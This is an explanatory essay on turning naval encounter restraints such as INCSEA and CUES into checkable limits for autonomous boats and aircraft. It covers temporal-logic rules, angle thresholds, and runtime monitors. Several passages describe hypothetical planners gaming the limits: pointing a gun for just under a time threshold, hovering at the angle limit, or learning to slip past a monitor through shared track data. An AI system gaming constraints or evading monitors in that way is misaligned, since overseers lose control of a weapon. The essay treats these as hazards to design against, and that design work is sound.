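# Encoding Military Encounter Restraints in Autonomous Ships and Aircraft

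## What the encounter rules forbid and whom they address

Warships and military aircraft of states at peace, including rivals, regularly meet on and above the high seas. Since 1972 governments and navies have agreed several sets of rules for these meetings. Part of each set deals with collisions. The rest covers conduct that may injure nobody but resembles the start of an attack, such as training a gun on the other ship or flying a mock bombing run at it. An encounter restraint is a rule against this kind of threatening but non-violent conduct. The drafters wrote these restraints for captains and pilots, but navies now also operate uncrewed boats, ships and aircraft, some of which choose their own movements. Can engineers build the restraints into these craft as limits the software cannot cross, so that none makes a threatening move without a human order?

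Suppose an armed, uncrewed boat is patrolling international waters in peacetime. Its machine gun and best camera share a stabilised mount, so they always point the same way. The boat's task is to identify every vessel it meets. When a foreign frigate appears, the picture at two miles is poor, so the software turns the mount towards the frigate's bridge and steers closer. At one mile, a lookout on the frigate reports a small, fast craft approaching with its gun trained on the bridge. The frigate's captain cannot tell whether an officer ordered this, whether an operator ashore has the controls, or whether anyone is watching. Nobody ordered it, and the software aimed the gun at the bridge only because it was pointing the camera there.

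The boat is an uncrewed platform, meaning a ship, boat or aircraft with nobody aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or its own software does. (The 2017 edition of the US handbook on the law of naval operations, which the US ocean agency NOAA hosts, likewise describes unmanned surface vehicles as "either autonomous or remotely navigated".) The software that chose to turn the mount is the planner, which selects the platform's next action. It is often a learned model, meaning that its behaviour comes more from training on data than from written instructions. A hard constraint blocks an action even if the planner would choose it. A penalty only lowers the action's score, so the planner can still choose it. For example, a planner that loses ten points for pointing its gun at a ship but gains twelve for identifying the ship will point the gun.

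### The texts and their legal force

The Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) is the oldest of the agreements and the only binding one. Several incidents in the Sea of Japan led Washington to propose talks in April 1968 on how the American and Soviet fleets might stop harassing each other. Moscow did not answer until November 1970, and the US Secretary of the Navy and the commander-in-chief of the Soviet Navy signed the agreement on 25 May 1972. This history comes from the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), a standing instruction to American crews. A 1973 protocol extended some of the protection to non-military ships, and the two governments amended the agreement again in 1998. The current US handbook on the law of naval operations, the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCTP 11-10B*, describes INCSEA as a binding bilateral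 agreement, to which Russia and Ukraine succeeded when the Soviet Union dissolved. Article III contains the rules for ships and Article IV those for aircraft.

CUES, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, came four decades later. The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum of navies, approved it in Qingdao on 22 April 2014, twenty years after New Zealand first proposed it. Participating navies adopt it voluntarily. By its own terms it is neither an international agreement nor a treaty, and the symposium will not arbitrate disputes that arise from its use. The symposium did not publish the final version at the time, according to the Reuters report in gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*. An English text circulates in a private bilingual transcription under the code's Japanese title, *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), but it contains typing errors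 and its compiler does not guarantee its accuracy. Its most important item, the list of guns, missiles and fire-control radars, can be checked independently against Zhou (2014), *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*, a paraphrase by a Chinese military scholar four days after the vote, which has the same list.

China had long resisted a bilateral arrangement with Washington because it would have implied a relationship like the one Washington had with the Soviet Union, according to a press report carried by U.S. Pacific Command. But the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on 10 November 2014. The preamble of the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) cites the international collision regulations and notes that both navies had helped to develop CUES. This first version gave detailed rules only for encounters between surface ships. A supplement,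 the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015), added an annex on encounters between aircraft.

The memorandum does not bind either side, and the air annex is looser still. Pilots are to follow its rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements," according to The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015). A Lowy Institute commentary found the phrase "if mission permits" in several places and read it as allowing either side to set the rules aside in some circumstances. The journalist Ellen Tordesillas relays an article by Bonnie Glaser, an analyst of Chinese security policy, that gives four examples of acts the annex lists as ones to avoid. Glaser introduces them with "including", so the annex may well list more.

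The newest text in the group is the *2018 Guidelines for Air Military Encounters* (2018) from the ADMM, the meeting of defence ministers of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The guidelines are "non-binding, voluntary", cover unintentional encounters between military aircraft over the high seas, and are open to air forces from outside the association. For ships, the ministers mostly referred members to CUES. Their later guidelines on maritime interaction (ADMM, 2019) state that members "should" follow communication procedures based on CUES, but only that naval ships and aircraft "may refer to" its provisions on assurance measures. CUES places its encounter restraints under that heading.

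The table compares the restraints on each act. The INCSEA column combines the handbook's summary with the U.S. Navy's list of prohibited acts.

| Act | INCSEA (1972, as amended) | CUES (2014) | US–China air annex (2015), as Tordesillas relays it | ASEAN air guidelines (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes or other weapons | Forbidden, towards ships and aircraft | Avoid: 2.8.1(a) | No item reported | No separate item; see simulated attacks |
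| Pointing a fire-control radar | Not named | Avoid: 2.8.1(a) | No item reported | Not named |
| Launching flares or other objects towards the other unit | Forbidden | Avoid, except in distress: 2.8.1(b) | No item reported | Avoid, except in distress |
| Lighting up a ship's bridge or a cockpit | Forbidden | Avoid: 2.8.1(c) | No item reported | Not named |
| Using a laser so as to harm people or equipment | Forbidden | Avoid: 2.8.1(d) | Avoid | Avoid |
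| Simulated attacks by aircraft | Forbidden | Avoid near ships: 2.8.1(e) | No item reported | Avoid near military aircraft |
| Aerobatics | Forbidden over ships | Avoid near ships: 2.8.1(e) | No item reported | Avoid near military aircraft |
| Approaching aircraft at an uncontrolled closure rate | General duty of caution in approaching | Not in 2.8.1 | Avoid | Avoid |
| Hampering the launch and recovery of aircraft | Ships must keep well clear; aircraft must take the greatest care | Not in 2.8.1 | Avoid | Avoid |
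| Interfering with communications | Forbidden if intentional | Treated as a possible safety hazard: 2.9.1 | No item reported | Not named |

INCSEA does not name fire-control radar, a radar or radar mode that tracks a target precisely enough to direct a weapon at it. The handbook's summary and the Navy's list both give "guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes or other weapons", and Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area*, quotes the same three weapons from the treaty. A radar that guides a missile could be read as part of the missile system, and so as one of the "other weapons", but the opposite reading is at least as natural, since a radar beam does no damage. CUES includes fire-control radars in its list, between missiles and torpedo tubes, which settles the point for the navies that follow it. An engineer who used INCSEA alone as the specification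 could therefore build a boat that never points its gun at a Russian ship but is free to track that ship with its fire-control radar.

The sources differ on the laser row. The handbook does not mention lasers among INCSEA's principal provisions, but places them under a separate US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which took effect in 1990. The Navy's instruction lists harmful laser use under both agreements. It is probably the fuller guide, since it describes INCSEA as amended in 1998.

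### Why these acts and not others

To attack a ship, an attacker finds it with a search radar or by eye, tracks it closely enough to aim, points the weapon, moves into range, and fires. Until the attacker fires, the other side cannot tell a real attack from an imitation by watching it. The restraints cover nearly everything the other side can observe before that point, including aiming a gun, holding a fire-control radar on one target, and flying an armed aircraft steeply towards a ship. Lighting up a bridge at night or dazzling a pilot would also make sense as preparation for an attack, because it blinds the people who would have to respond.

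Those on the receiving end must therefore decide quickly what the act means. Armed forces work under rules of engagement, the orders that tell a commander when to use force. Under those rules, a commander who judges that another unit is about to attack, a finding known as hostile intent, may be entitled to fire first. For example, an electronic-warfare operator might tell the captain that an approaching aircraft's radar has stopped sweeping and is now following their ship. If the aircraft is within missile range, that change may be the last warning before a launch. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers ten nautical miles in about a minute. A burst from the uncrewed boat's machine gun, fired from one mile away, would arrive within seconds. If the captain waits to be certain of an attack, the ship may be hit first.

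The restraints keep such signals out of ordinary peacetime encounters. If ships do not routinely aim at each other, a captain can treat an aimed gun as a warning and has less reason to be nervous when there is none. The rule becomes less useful to everyone when some units break it casually, for whatever reason. If a fleet of uncrewed boats turned their guns towards passing ships whenever their cameras needed a better angle, other navies would learn to ignore real warnings, or sooner or later somebody would be provoked into shooting at one of the boats.

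### A commander's judgement

According to the handbook, INCSEA's purpose is to minimise "harassing actions and navigational one-upmanship". People do these things deliberately, out of rivalry or on instructions. The drafters wrote for officers who knew what aiming a gun at another ship would convey.

The later texts state explicitly whom they address. CUES begins its list by telling commanding officers to consider the consequences before doing anything that others could misinterpret. The list's wording, "Actions the prudent commander might generally avoid include", leaves the commander discretion. "Might" is weaker than "should", "generally" allows unnamed exceptions, and "include" leaves the list open. The ASEAN guidelines are slightly firmer, with "A prudent pilot should generally avoid", and they also give the aircraft commander the task of deciding whether another aircraft is a threat.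 INCSEA's prohibitions have no such softening, but the U.S. Navy tells its commands to comply with both the letter and the spirit of the agreement, and complying with the spirit also depends on an officer's understanding of it.

Rules written this way suit people. A competent captain knows what others could misinterpret without needing a definition, and can recognise the rare case in which a listed act is harmless or necessary. A software planner has this knowledge only if someone supplies it, and no sensor reading corresponds to "prudent". Even the safe distance in CUES depends partly on crew training and on how well each side understands the other's intentions. Glaser notes that the US–China air annex also leaves the distance between aircraft to circumstances.

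CUES tells commanders to avoid the "simulation of attacks by aiming" weapons. Read strictly, this forbids simulating an attack, and aiming is only the means. The uncrewed boat in the example was only trying to identify the frigate, so a lawyer for its owners could argue with some justice that it kept the rule. That would not reassure the frigate's captain, because what the boat did looked exactly like a simulated attack.

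Naval practice seems to favour the captain's side of that argument. For a complaint about a "gun-training incident", the U.S. Navy considers it necessary to have video or a series of photographs showing how the weapon and the reporting ship moved. The complaint need not prove what the other gunner intended. If navies judge breaches by people this way, it is reasonable to judge a machine by the same outward test, which is also the only one software could apply to itself. This test makes the rule stricter than its text, because an innocent movement of the gun mount now counts as a breach. A navy that turns "might generally avoid" into a hard constraint also holds its autonomous boats to a stricter rule than its captains, and it must decide in advance on the exceptions that "generally" left to the person on the bridge.

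Collision rules give engineers a much easier starting point than encounter restraints do. The international collision regulations bind warships and merchant ships alike, and INCSEA itself requires compliance with them. They concern physical danger. From the positions, courses and speeds of two vessels, a computer can work out the closest point of approach, which is the smallest distance the two will reach if neither changes course or speed. This figure is the same for every observer, although the regulations also appeal to good seamanship and so require some judgement. An encounter restraint can be broken even when there is no risk of collision. If the boat ran parallel to the frigate at a steady distance of one mile with its gun trained on the bridge, the closest point of approach would be one mile and a collision-avoidance program would report no problem.

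The two kinds of danger often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. Glaser describes a Chinese fighter that came within 30 feet of a US P-8 patrol aircraft in 2014 and purportedly performed a barrel roll to display its weapons. Flying that close could have caused an accidental collision that killed both crews. The roll also sent a message, which the US crew could have understood from much further away. Some items on the lists concern physical harm. CUES defines the laser rule by harm to people or equipment, and a flare fired at a ship can start a fire. But aiming a weapon at a ship or holding a tracking radar on it is dangerous only because of how the other crew may interpret it.

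The restraints also apply only among the armed forces that accepted them. CUES covers naval ships and naval aircraft. The article *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* objects that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft, to which the code does not apply. A navy could still program its own boats to show the same restraint towards a coastguard cutter or a trawler, though CUES would not oblige it to.

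### Orders, errors and software

A government may order a threatening act by an uncrewed platform. For example, it may tell a boat's operators to train the gun on another state's ship to warn it away. The act then sends the message the government intended, and if it breaks an agreement, the breach is a policy matter for diplomats.

It can also begin with human error, as when an operator at a remote console leaves the mount locked on to a passing ship, or a technician selects a radar tracking mode during a test. Crewed ships have always had this problem, and navies deal with it through training, discipline and explanation afterwards. Under the U.S. Navy's INCSEA procedures, units report a possible violation promptly by message, and the head of the Navy can use those reports to discuss the incident with the Russian naval attaché shortly after it happens.

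A threatening act can also begin in the software, without an order, even when the planner is working properly. In the example, the gun was aimed as a side effect of how somebody had mounted the camera. A planner might likewise switch to a more precise radar mode to reduce the error in a contact's position, or take the fastest line towards a ship because the mission rewards speed. A person ordered the patrol in each case, but the threatening act was unordered because nobody with authority chose or approved it, and perhaps nobody foresaw it.

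The case for encoding encounter restraints rests on this conduct that nobody ordered. A hard constraint might also catch some operators' mistakes, if it checks commands from the console as well as the planner. It cannot settle whether a government should deliberately send a threat. But whether someone gave an order or made an error, that person can be asked what happened, and the existing arrangements assume that there is such a person. When the software acted alone, the boat's owners can only report that nobody meant anything by it. The frigate's captain could not have known that at one mile, and the captain's government has little reason to believe it afterwards.

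## Turning a written restraint into a condition a machine can check

CUES advises commanders not to aim guns "in the direction of" ships they meet. An officer can follow that advice without further instruction, but the computer that controls a gun mount can only compare numbers, such as the mount's direction and the bearing of a radar contact. Somebody must therefore decide beforehand which numbers count as aiming.

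### From sentence to test

Engineers first have to identify the forbidden act. Software can measure where a gun points, but not whether it is simulating an attack. For the patrol boat with its gun and camera on one mount, the forbidden act therefore becomes pointing the gun at a foreign naval unit, whatever the reason.

Each part of that phrase needs a quantity. For pointing, it is the angle between the gun's boresight (the line along which it points) and the line from the boat to the other unit. The condition also needs a maximum distance, because a gun lined up with a frigate forty miles away, over the horizon, threatens nobody. "Foreign naval unit" is harder to check, since the boat has to classify whatever its radar and cameras detect. CUES counts uncrewed aircraft as naval aircraft, so the gun must not point at a drone launched from the frigate either.

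CUES is little help in setting thresholds, which is the next step. *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* uses the nautical mile as its unit of distance but gives no minimum distance between ships and no angle that counts as aiming. It lists seven factors for the captain to weigh in judging a "safe distance", including visibility, traffic and engine reliability. A program could measure some of these, but it could hardly measure another of them, how well the captain understands the other ship's intentions.

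Once the thresholds are set, the exceptions have to be encoded. CUES allows signal rockets in cases of distress. That is easy to write as a rule that keeps the launcher locked unless someone has declared distress, but the navy still has to decide who may declare it on a boat with nobody aboard. Self-defence and war are much harder to encode. For now, both can be represented by a single switch that turns the restraints on or off and that only an authorised person can change.

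Finally, the engineers test the condition on cases with known answers. If the frigate passes while the gun is stowed, the software should allow it. If the mount follows the frigate's bridge for a minute, the software should flag a violation. Officers may well disagree about whether to allow the mount to sweep across the frigate for half a second on its way to look at something else, and it is better to discover that disagreement before the boat sails.

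Costello and Xu (2023), in *Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance*, followed much the same steps for the international collision regulations. They watched a US Navy crew during a seven-month deployment, interviewed senior officers, and divided an encounter between two ships into six phases. The regulations don't give a distance for "risk of collision", so Costello and Xu used a rule of thumb from cautious captains. Under this rule, another vessel counts as a threat if its closest point of approach will be within three nautical miles off the bow, two off the beam or one off the stern. From this they drew a state machine, a diagram of twelve situations and the events that lead from one to another, and then a flow chart that programmers could turn into code. They also used a table to check that every combination of conditions led to exactly one outcome.

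Costello and Xu did modest testing, working by hand through ten exam questions from the Navy's school for surface warfare officers. The flow chart led to the right answer each time, provided its assumptions about the sensors held. They also applied it to the fatal collision between the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* and a container ship off Japan in June 2017, and concluded that it would have prevented the accident. In their account, the software has reached its "shall maneuver" state when the ships are five miles apart, but the specification seems to reserve that state for a much closer contact. Running code would have exposed this mismatch, which a reader can miss. Costello and Xu acknowledge that they left out much, including poor visibility, shallow water, emergencies and encounters with more than one ship, and they do not claim to have formally verified the specification.

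The method also applies to encounter restraints, even if the numbers do not. The three-mile figure came from the habits of experienced captains, not from the regulations. A navy could find a gun angle the same way, by asking gunnery officers and lookouts what they would regard as aiming.

### What the platform has to know

Some restraints depend only on the platform's own state, such as whether a laser is on or a torpedo tube is open. A sensor inside the hull can detect this, and a technician can test the whole arrangement while the ship is at the pier.

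Other restraints depend on the position of another unit, such as limits on where a gun points or how fast one aircraft closes on another. To check these, the software must detect, recognise and track the other unit, and all three tasks become less reliable in rain, darkness or heavy traffic. If the radar misses a frigate, the software will not flag a gun pointed at it.

Other restraints depend on how people will interpret an act. No instrument on the boat can measure whether a fast run towards a frigate is a "simulated attack", or whether a manoeuvre "could be misinterpreted". That depends on what the frigate's crew can see, how they have trained and perhaps what happened recently between the two navies. Engineers encoding such a restraint have to predict a human judgement, and the only good way to test the prediction is to show encounters to experienced officers and ask how they would interpret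 them.

Encoding gets harder in this order because each group adds something the platform is less able to check. The table sorts the main restraints by the easiest condition that might be enough to encode each one.

| Restraint | Knowledge needed | A condition software could check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use of lasers | Own state | Laser off |
| Launching signal rockets or other objects | Own state | Launcher locked unless someone has declared distress |
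| Aiming torpedo tubes | Own state | Tubes shut |
| Aiming a gun | Own state and the other unit's position | Angle between boresight and the other unit, within a set range |
| Lighting up a bridge or cockpit | Own state and the other unit's position | Angle between searchlight and the other unit, within a set range |
| Uncontrolled closure on an aircraft | Own state and the other unit's position and speed | Highest closing speed allowed at each distance |
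| Aerobatics near ships | Own state and the ship's position | Limits on bank and pitch within a set range |
| Simulated attacks | An observer's reading | No direct measure, only stand-ins such as course, speed and height |
| Acts that "could be misinterpreted" | An observer's reading | None |

Engineers can often move a restraint into an easier group by making it stricter. Whether a laser breaks the CUES rule depends on the harm it does, and so on who is in the beam and how strong the beam is. Requiring all lasers to stay off removes the need to judge harm, but it also rules out using a laser rangefinder. Stricter rules for guns need more care. A rule that locks the gun straight ahead can be checked from the boat's own state, but if the boat then heads for the frigate, the gun points at the frigate too. Locking the barrel at a steep upward angle would work better.

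### The gun rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements whose truth can change over time. It starts with simple claims that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the frigate is within three miles", and joins them with "and", "not" and "if … then". It then adds operators for time. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, use three of these:

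- G(φ), "always": φ is true at every future time step.
- F(φ), "eventually": φ is true at one future time step or more.
- φ U ψ, "until": φ stays true until ψ becomes true.

A subscript limits the operator to a period, so F with the subscript [0, 60] means "at some point in the next 60 seconds".

The gun rule then fits on one line:

G( (in force ∧ d ≤ R) → α > θ )

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The distance to a foreign unit is d, and R is the range within which the rule applies. The angle between the gun's boresight and the line to that unit is α, and θ is the limit that α must exceed. The formula requires the boresight to be more than θ away from a foreign unit whenever the restraints are in force and that unit is within range R. If the gun points due east (090°) and the frigate bears 075°, α is 15°, which is acceptable with a θ of 10° but not with a θ of 20°.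 The software would repeat this check several times a second for every foreign unit it tracks.

An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. The rule therefore holds automatically when no foreign unit is within range, and also when the boat has failed to detect one or has misidentified it as a friendly ship. Engineers would therefore do well to treat every unidentified contact as foreign, and to stow the gun if the radar fails.

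As written, the rule also forbids the half-second sweep across the frigate. A more lenient version could forbid only pointing that lasts for, say, three seconds. Krasowski and Althoff do something similar with collisions, where an encounter triggers the duty to give way only if it is set to persist for a reaction time of 60 seconds. This leniency is risky with a gun mount, because a planner that gains from a clear picture of the frigate could point the mount at it for 2.9 seconds, turn it away briefly, and do this repeatedly. The strict version prevents this, but the mount will sometimes have to turn the longer way round to avoid crossing the frigate.

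### Choosing the angle and the range

Suppose the boat and a 130-metre frigate pass on opposite, parallel courses one nautical mile (1,852 metres) apart, with a combined speed of 35 knots. These figures and the sensor errors below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

The radar track marks the middle of the frigate. From a mile away, the bow and stern each lie about 2.0° from that point. Suppose the track's bearing can be wrong by up to 1° and the mount's reported direction by up to 0.5°. If the data are one second old, the frigate's bearing will have shifted by about another 0.6°. In the worst case, these errors add up to 2.1°. To be sure that the gun is not pointing at any part of the hull, the measured angle must exceed 4.1° (2.0° plus 2.1°).

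An engineer who considered only the frigate's size might have chosen a θ of 2°. With errors of up to 2.1°, the software could then report that the restraint was being followed while the gun pointed at the middle of the frigate.

The answer also changes with distance, because a nearby ship looks larger and its bearing shifts faster.

| Passing distance | Half the frigate's length | Track and mount errors | One second's delay | Smallest adequate θ |
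|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 0.7° | 1.5° | 0.2° | 2.4° |
| 1 nautical mile | 2.0° | 1.5° | 0.6° | 4.1° |
| 0.25 nautical miles | 8.0° | 1.5° | 2.2° | 11.7° |

Either θ grows as the distance shrinks, or the engineers choose one value that is large enough for the closest pass they expect.

The condition so far only keeps the gun from pointing at the frigate's hull. The frigate's lookout must also be able to see that it points elsewhere. A 1.5-metre barrel looks like a dot when it points almost straight at the viewer. The unaided eye can make out details of about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), or roughly half a metre at one mile. By that estimate, the barrel would have to point about 21° away from the lookout before its sideways extent was visible. With steady seven-power binoculars, about 3° would be enough. So with a θ of 5°, the gun would never point at the frigate,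 but a lookout without binoculars could honestly report that it might be pointing at the ship. A θ of about 20° is a better choice, and would also keep the gun from pointing at the hull at distances down to roughly 250 metres.

Raising θ to 30° as a precaution would cause problems. With R at three miles, a gun stowed straight ahead would break the rule from the moment the frigate came within three miles until it was two miles away, nearly two minutes in all, even though the boat was only holding its course. (With a θ of 20°, this would last about eight seconds.) To comply, the boat would have to swing its gun away from an approaching warship, and the movement might attract the attention that the rule is meant to avoid. Each foreign ship would also close off 60° of the horizon, so three ships in different directions could close off half of it. With the frigate a mile away, the camera on the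 mount could not look at anything within about a kilometre on either side of the ship, such as a dinghy in trouble.

Even a small θ stops that camera from looking at the frigate. The boat in the example needs a second camera on a mount without a gun, or it must identify ships before they come within R. Identifying them first is harder if R is large, because at ten miles the picture may be useless. But if R is too small, the frigate's crew, with good optics, may see the gun trained on them before the boat reaches R and has to turn it away. R should exceed the distance at which the crew can make out the gun, which the boat's designers can only estimate.

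Adding every error into one fixed angle is simple but rather crude. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses signal temporal logic, in which a rule yields a margin instead of true or false. For the gun rule, the margin would be α minus θ, so 3° means three degrees to spare and a negative number means a breach. When the measurements are uncertain, the margin becomes a range of values. The software can then react as soon as the lowest value in that range falls below zero, and it needs a wide safety zone only when its information is poor.

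They tested the idea on collision rules with a model tugboat and a model drillship in a laboratory pool. In head-on encounters with small waves, their monitor detected all eight encounters and the models never collided. A version that followed a single predicted path detected six of its eight encounters, and three of the eight ended in collision. A common measure based on the time to the closest point of approach did better than the single path, with one missed encounter and one collision in ten. The samples are tiny, and motion-capture cameras tracked both models almost perfectly, so the tests are little guide to performance with radar in bad weather. But the result agrees with the arithmetic above, since checking the worst case gives earlier and steadier warnings than checking the best guess. Dietrich and colleagues made a collision check more cautious by doubling its time horizon, and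 a simulated vessel then began to evade after 4.0 seconds on average instead of 6.8.

Their guarantee is probabilistic, because the regions in which they predicted the other vessel would move could miss up to about 4.5 per cent of its possible paths. Any rule that depends on what another ship will do next has this weakness. The gun rule has it much less, and is in this respect easier to encode than collision avoidance, because the boat controls its own mount and can turn the gun away whatever the frigate does.

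### Collision rules in logical form

Krasowski and Althoff ran the fullest test so far of a formal maritime rulebook, though only in simulation. Their rule for crossing encounters is typical. If another vessel approaches from the right on a collision course and the situation is set to last 60 seconds, the autonomous vessel must make a clear turn to the right within 130 seconds and be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds from the start. They wrote similar rules for head-on meetings, overtaking, holding course and emergencies, and proved that their decision logic followed from the rules. They then trained a planner by trial and error, letting it choose only actions that complied.

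For comparison, the researchers trained another planner with a penalty instead of a hard constraint, so that it lost points for dangerous behaviour near other vessels. On encounters that the researchers had constructed and held back for testing, the constrained planner never collided and never broke a rule. The planner with the penalty collided in 2.85 per cent of its runs and broke the rules a little over twice per run. It reached its destination slightly more often, in 90.7 per cent of runs compared with 86.3 per cent for the constrained planner.

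A loss of four or five percentage points seems acceptable. The loss was far larger when the researchers added the constraint only after training. The penalty-trained planner then complied with every rule but reached its destination in just 47.6 per cent of runs, probably because the constraint kept putting it in situations it had rarely met before. On 49 less severe encounters taken from recorded traffic off the US coast, the same change led to a loss of only about two points. A navy that wants its boats to follow encounter restraints should probably impose them during training as well as at sea.

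The experiment was also limited to two powered vessels on the open sea, and it assumed perfect knowledge of the other vessel's position. Krasowski and Althoff argue that nobody can yet verify encounters among three or more vessels, because the regulations can require a vessel to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another. (*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) addresses planning for several agents.) Even with two vessels, Krasowski and Althoff could not write a formula for a ship's duty to minimise the risk of collision in an emergency, because they found no usable definition in the regulations. They designed a sensible emergency manoeuvre instead, and it worked in every test, but they could not prove that it minimised risk.

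Krasowski and Althoff have since reused the formulas as part of a larger team. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) adapted the three rules for vessels that must give way and trained a planner partly by searching for situations in which it breaks them. The same kind of search would suit the gun rule. A computer could try thousands of combinations of ships, courses and sensor errors and look for those in which the gun ends up pointing at another ship's bridge.

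### When a number replaces a judgement

A lawyer or a seaman might object that the translation destroys the restraint's meaning. Phrases such as "could be misinterpreted" are open-textured, meaning that their drafters deliberately left them vague to fit situations nobody had foreseen. A fixed number cannot adapt in this way, so it will forbid some harmless acts and permit some alarming ones that the drafters would have condemned.

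*Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 collision rules lack specific, measurable quantities and were written for human seafarers. Researchers who supply the quantities disagree. The rules require a change of course to be large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other vessel. Heistand and Payne (2025), in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, give full marks for a turn of 30°, based on common practice, and mention case law that puts the figure at 35°. Krasowski and Althoff require 20°. For ships meeting on "nearly reciprocal" courses, they allow a deviation of 5°, while Dietrich and colleagues allow 10°. Sailors have argued over these phrases for decades and researchers still assign them different numbers, so they are unlikely to all accept one number for "could be misinterpreted".

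Still, some of these numbers come from sensible reasoning about observers. Heistand and Payne give full credit for a speed change of 5 knots or more, because the other vessel's crew would hardly notice the effect of a smaller change on the bow wave or wake. The estimate of what a lookout can see of a gun barrel follows the same logic. Their scoring system would make a poor hard constraint, because an encoded restraint has to hold however well the boat does elsewhere. The system takes a weighted average, so a vessel that passes rather too close can make up some of the loss by arriving on time. They designed it to compare versions of software and set no pass mark.

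The best reply to the objection is that engineers only need a condition at least as strict as the rule, not the rule's exact meaning. If the software blocks every act that a prudent commander would avoid, along with some that the commander would allow, the boat complies with the rule even though nobody has defined prudence. For example, any gun aimed at the frigate will fall inside a θ of 20°, even though that angle doesn't define "aiming", and keeping the gun stowed barely hinders a peacetime patrol.

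This reply seems right for lasers, launchers and torpedo tubes, and largely right for guns. But it holds only if the stricter condition covers every breach and the boat can operate without the harmless acts that the condition rules out. Both are doubtful for "simulated attack". A boat could keep its gun stowed and still run straight at the frigate at 40 knots, and no stricter limit on gun angle would prevent that. The engineers could add limits on closing speed and then on distance, but there would still be other ways to alarm a frigate. The boat also can't always keep its distance. In a crowded strait, a rule to stay three miles from every foreign warship might leave it with nowhere to go, or push it into the path of a tanker.

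Fixed limits also encourage behaviour that stops just short of them. A planner optimising for the best view may hold the gun at 20.1° and follow the frigate round for an hour, and the crew would find this very odd. The remedy is to set the limit at a point where a boat holding exactly to it would still look harmless. A trial with real lookouts could find that point for a gun angle, but for a fast approach it may depend on who is watching.

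Engineers can leave the judgement of hostile intent under rules of engagement out of the formula. To encode it, they would need software that interprets the other crew's behaviour, and a wrong answer could start a fight. The gun rule has no term for hostile intent, only a switch for whether the restraints are in force. As long as a person controls that switch, the software can keep the boat's gun pointed away from the frigate without assessing the intent of the frigate's crew.

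## Enforcing a limit that the planning software cannot override

Something on the patrol boat has to act when the formula shows that the gun is breaking the rule. Otherwise, the boat's computer could work out ten times a second that the barrel is pointing 3° from the frigate's bridge, record the breach, and leave the barrel where it is. Engineers can put the restraint in four places.

| Place | What goes in | What happens | What comes out | How it fails |
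|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | Simulated encounters and a score | The training program subtracts points when the gun nears a ship | A planner that usually avoids aiming | An unfamiliar situation, or a reward larger than the penalty |
| Filter on the planner's output | The proposed command and the tracks of nearby ships | The filter changes any command that would break the rule | The nearest permitted command | Wrong tracks, no permitted command left, or a path round the filter |
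| Separate monitor with a backup controller | The same, plus the mount's measured position | The monitor disconnects the planner when a breach is close | A fixed safe action, such as raising the barrel | A late switch, or a backup action that is unsafe in the circumstances |
| Physical interlock | The position of a key or switch | A relay cuts the power, or a steel stop blocks the mount | No movement | A stuck relay, a forgotten bypass, or a gun frozen in the wrong place |

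The penalty affects the planner only during training. At sea, the planner's commands go straight to the mount. It has learned to avoid aiming, but this tendency may not carry over to a type of ship that it never encountered in simulation. Raising the penalty from ten points to a million would not change that. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on safety filters, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) add that such penalties are difficult to weight and guarantee nothing in operation. For example, Krasowski and Althoff's penalty-trained planner still collided with other vessels in testing.

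The filter, the monitor and the interlock are hard constraints because each stands between the planner's command and the motor while the boat is at sea. Suppose the frigate bears 075°, θ is 20°, and the planner commands the mount to turn to 078°. A filter would send the mount to just past 095°, the nearest direction the rule permits. A monitor would replace the planner with a backup controller, a short program that can only raise the barrel to a steep angle and hold it there.

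An interlock needs no software. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift whose doors cannot open while it is moving, and naval guns have long had cut-outs that stop them from firing into their own ship's superstructure. On the patrol boat, a key could open the circuit that powers the mount, and no command from the planner could close it again. But the circuit cannot take the frigate's position into account, so the mount can either point anywhere or not move at all. If the relay cuts the power while the barrel is pointing at the frigate, the barrel stays there until somebody restores power. The barrel should therefore lock in its raised position before the circuit opens. An interlock is probably enough for a simple restraint such as keeping a laser off.

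Putting a restraint in one of these three places does not guarantee that it will hold. If a maintenance port can send commands directly to the mount, those commands never reach the filter. If the planner and the filter share a computer, one fault can disable both. Shared data is a less obvious weakness. If the planner's own vision software decides which contacts are foreign warships and passes the list to the monitor, a planner rewarded for clear pictures might learn, without anyone intending it, that the gun moves freely whenever a contact drops off the list. The monitor should therefore get its tracks directly from the radar. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) follows a similar principle by setting non-negotiable limits that apply to every drone independently of the software that reasons about the mission.

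### Runtime assurance

In a runtime assurance design, a simple monitor checks each command from the planner and substitutes a safe one when the command would break a limit. Engineers test the monitor separately from the planner. Hobbs and colleagues require the monitor first to keep the vehicle within its limits and, subject to that, to change the planner's commands as little as possible. The monitor does not depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network, an ordinary program or a human pilot.

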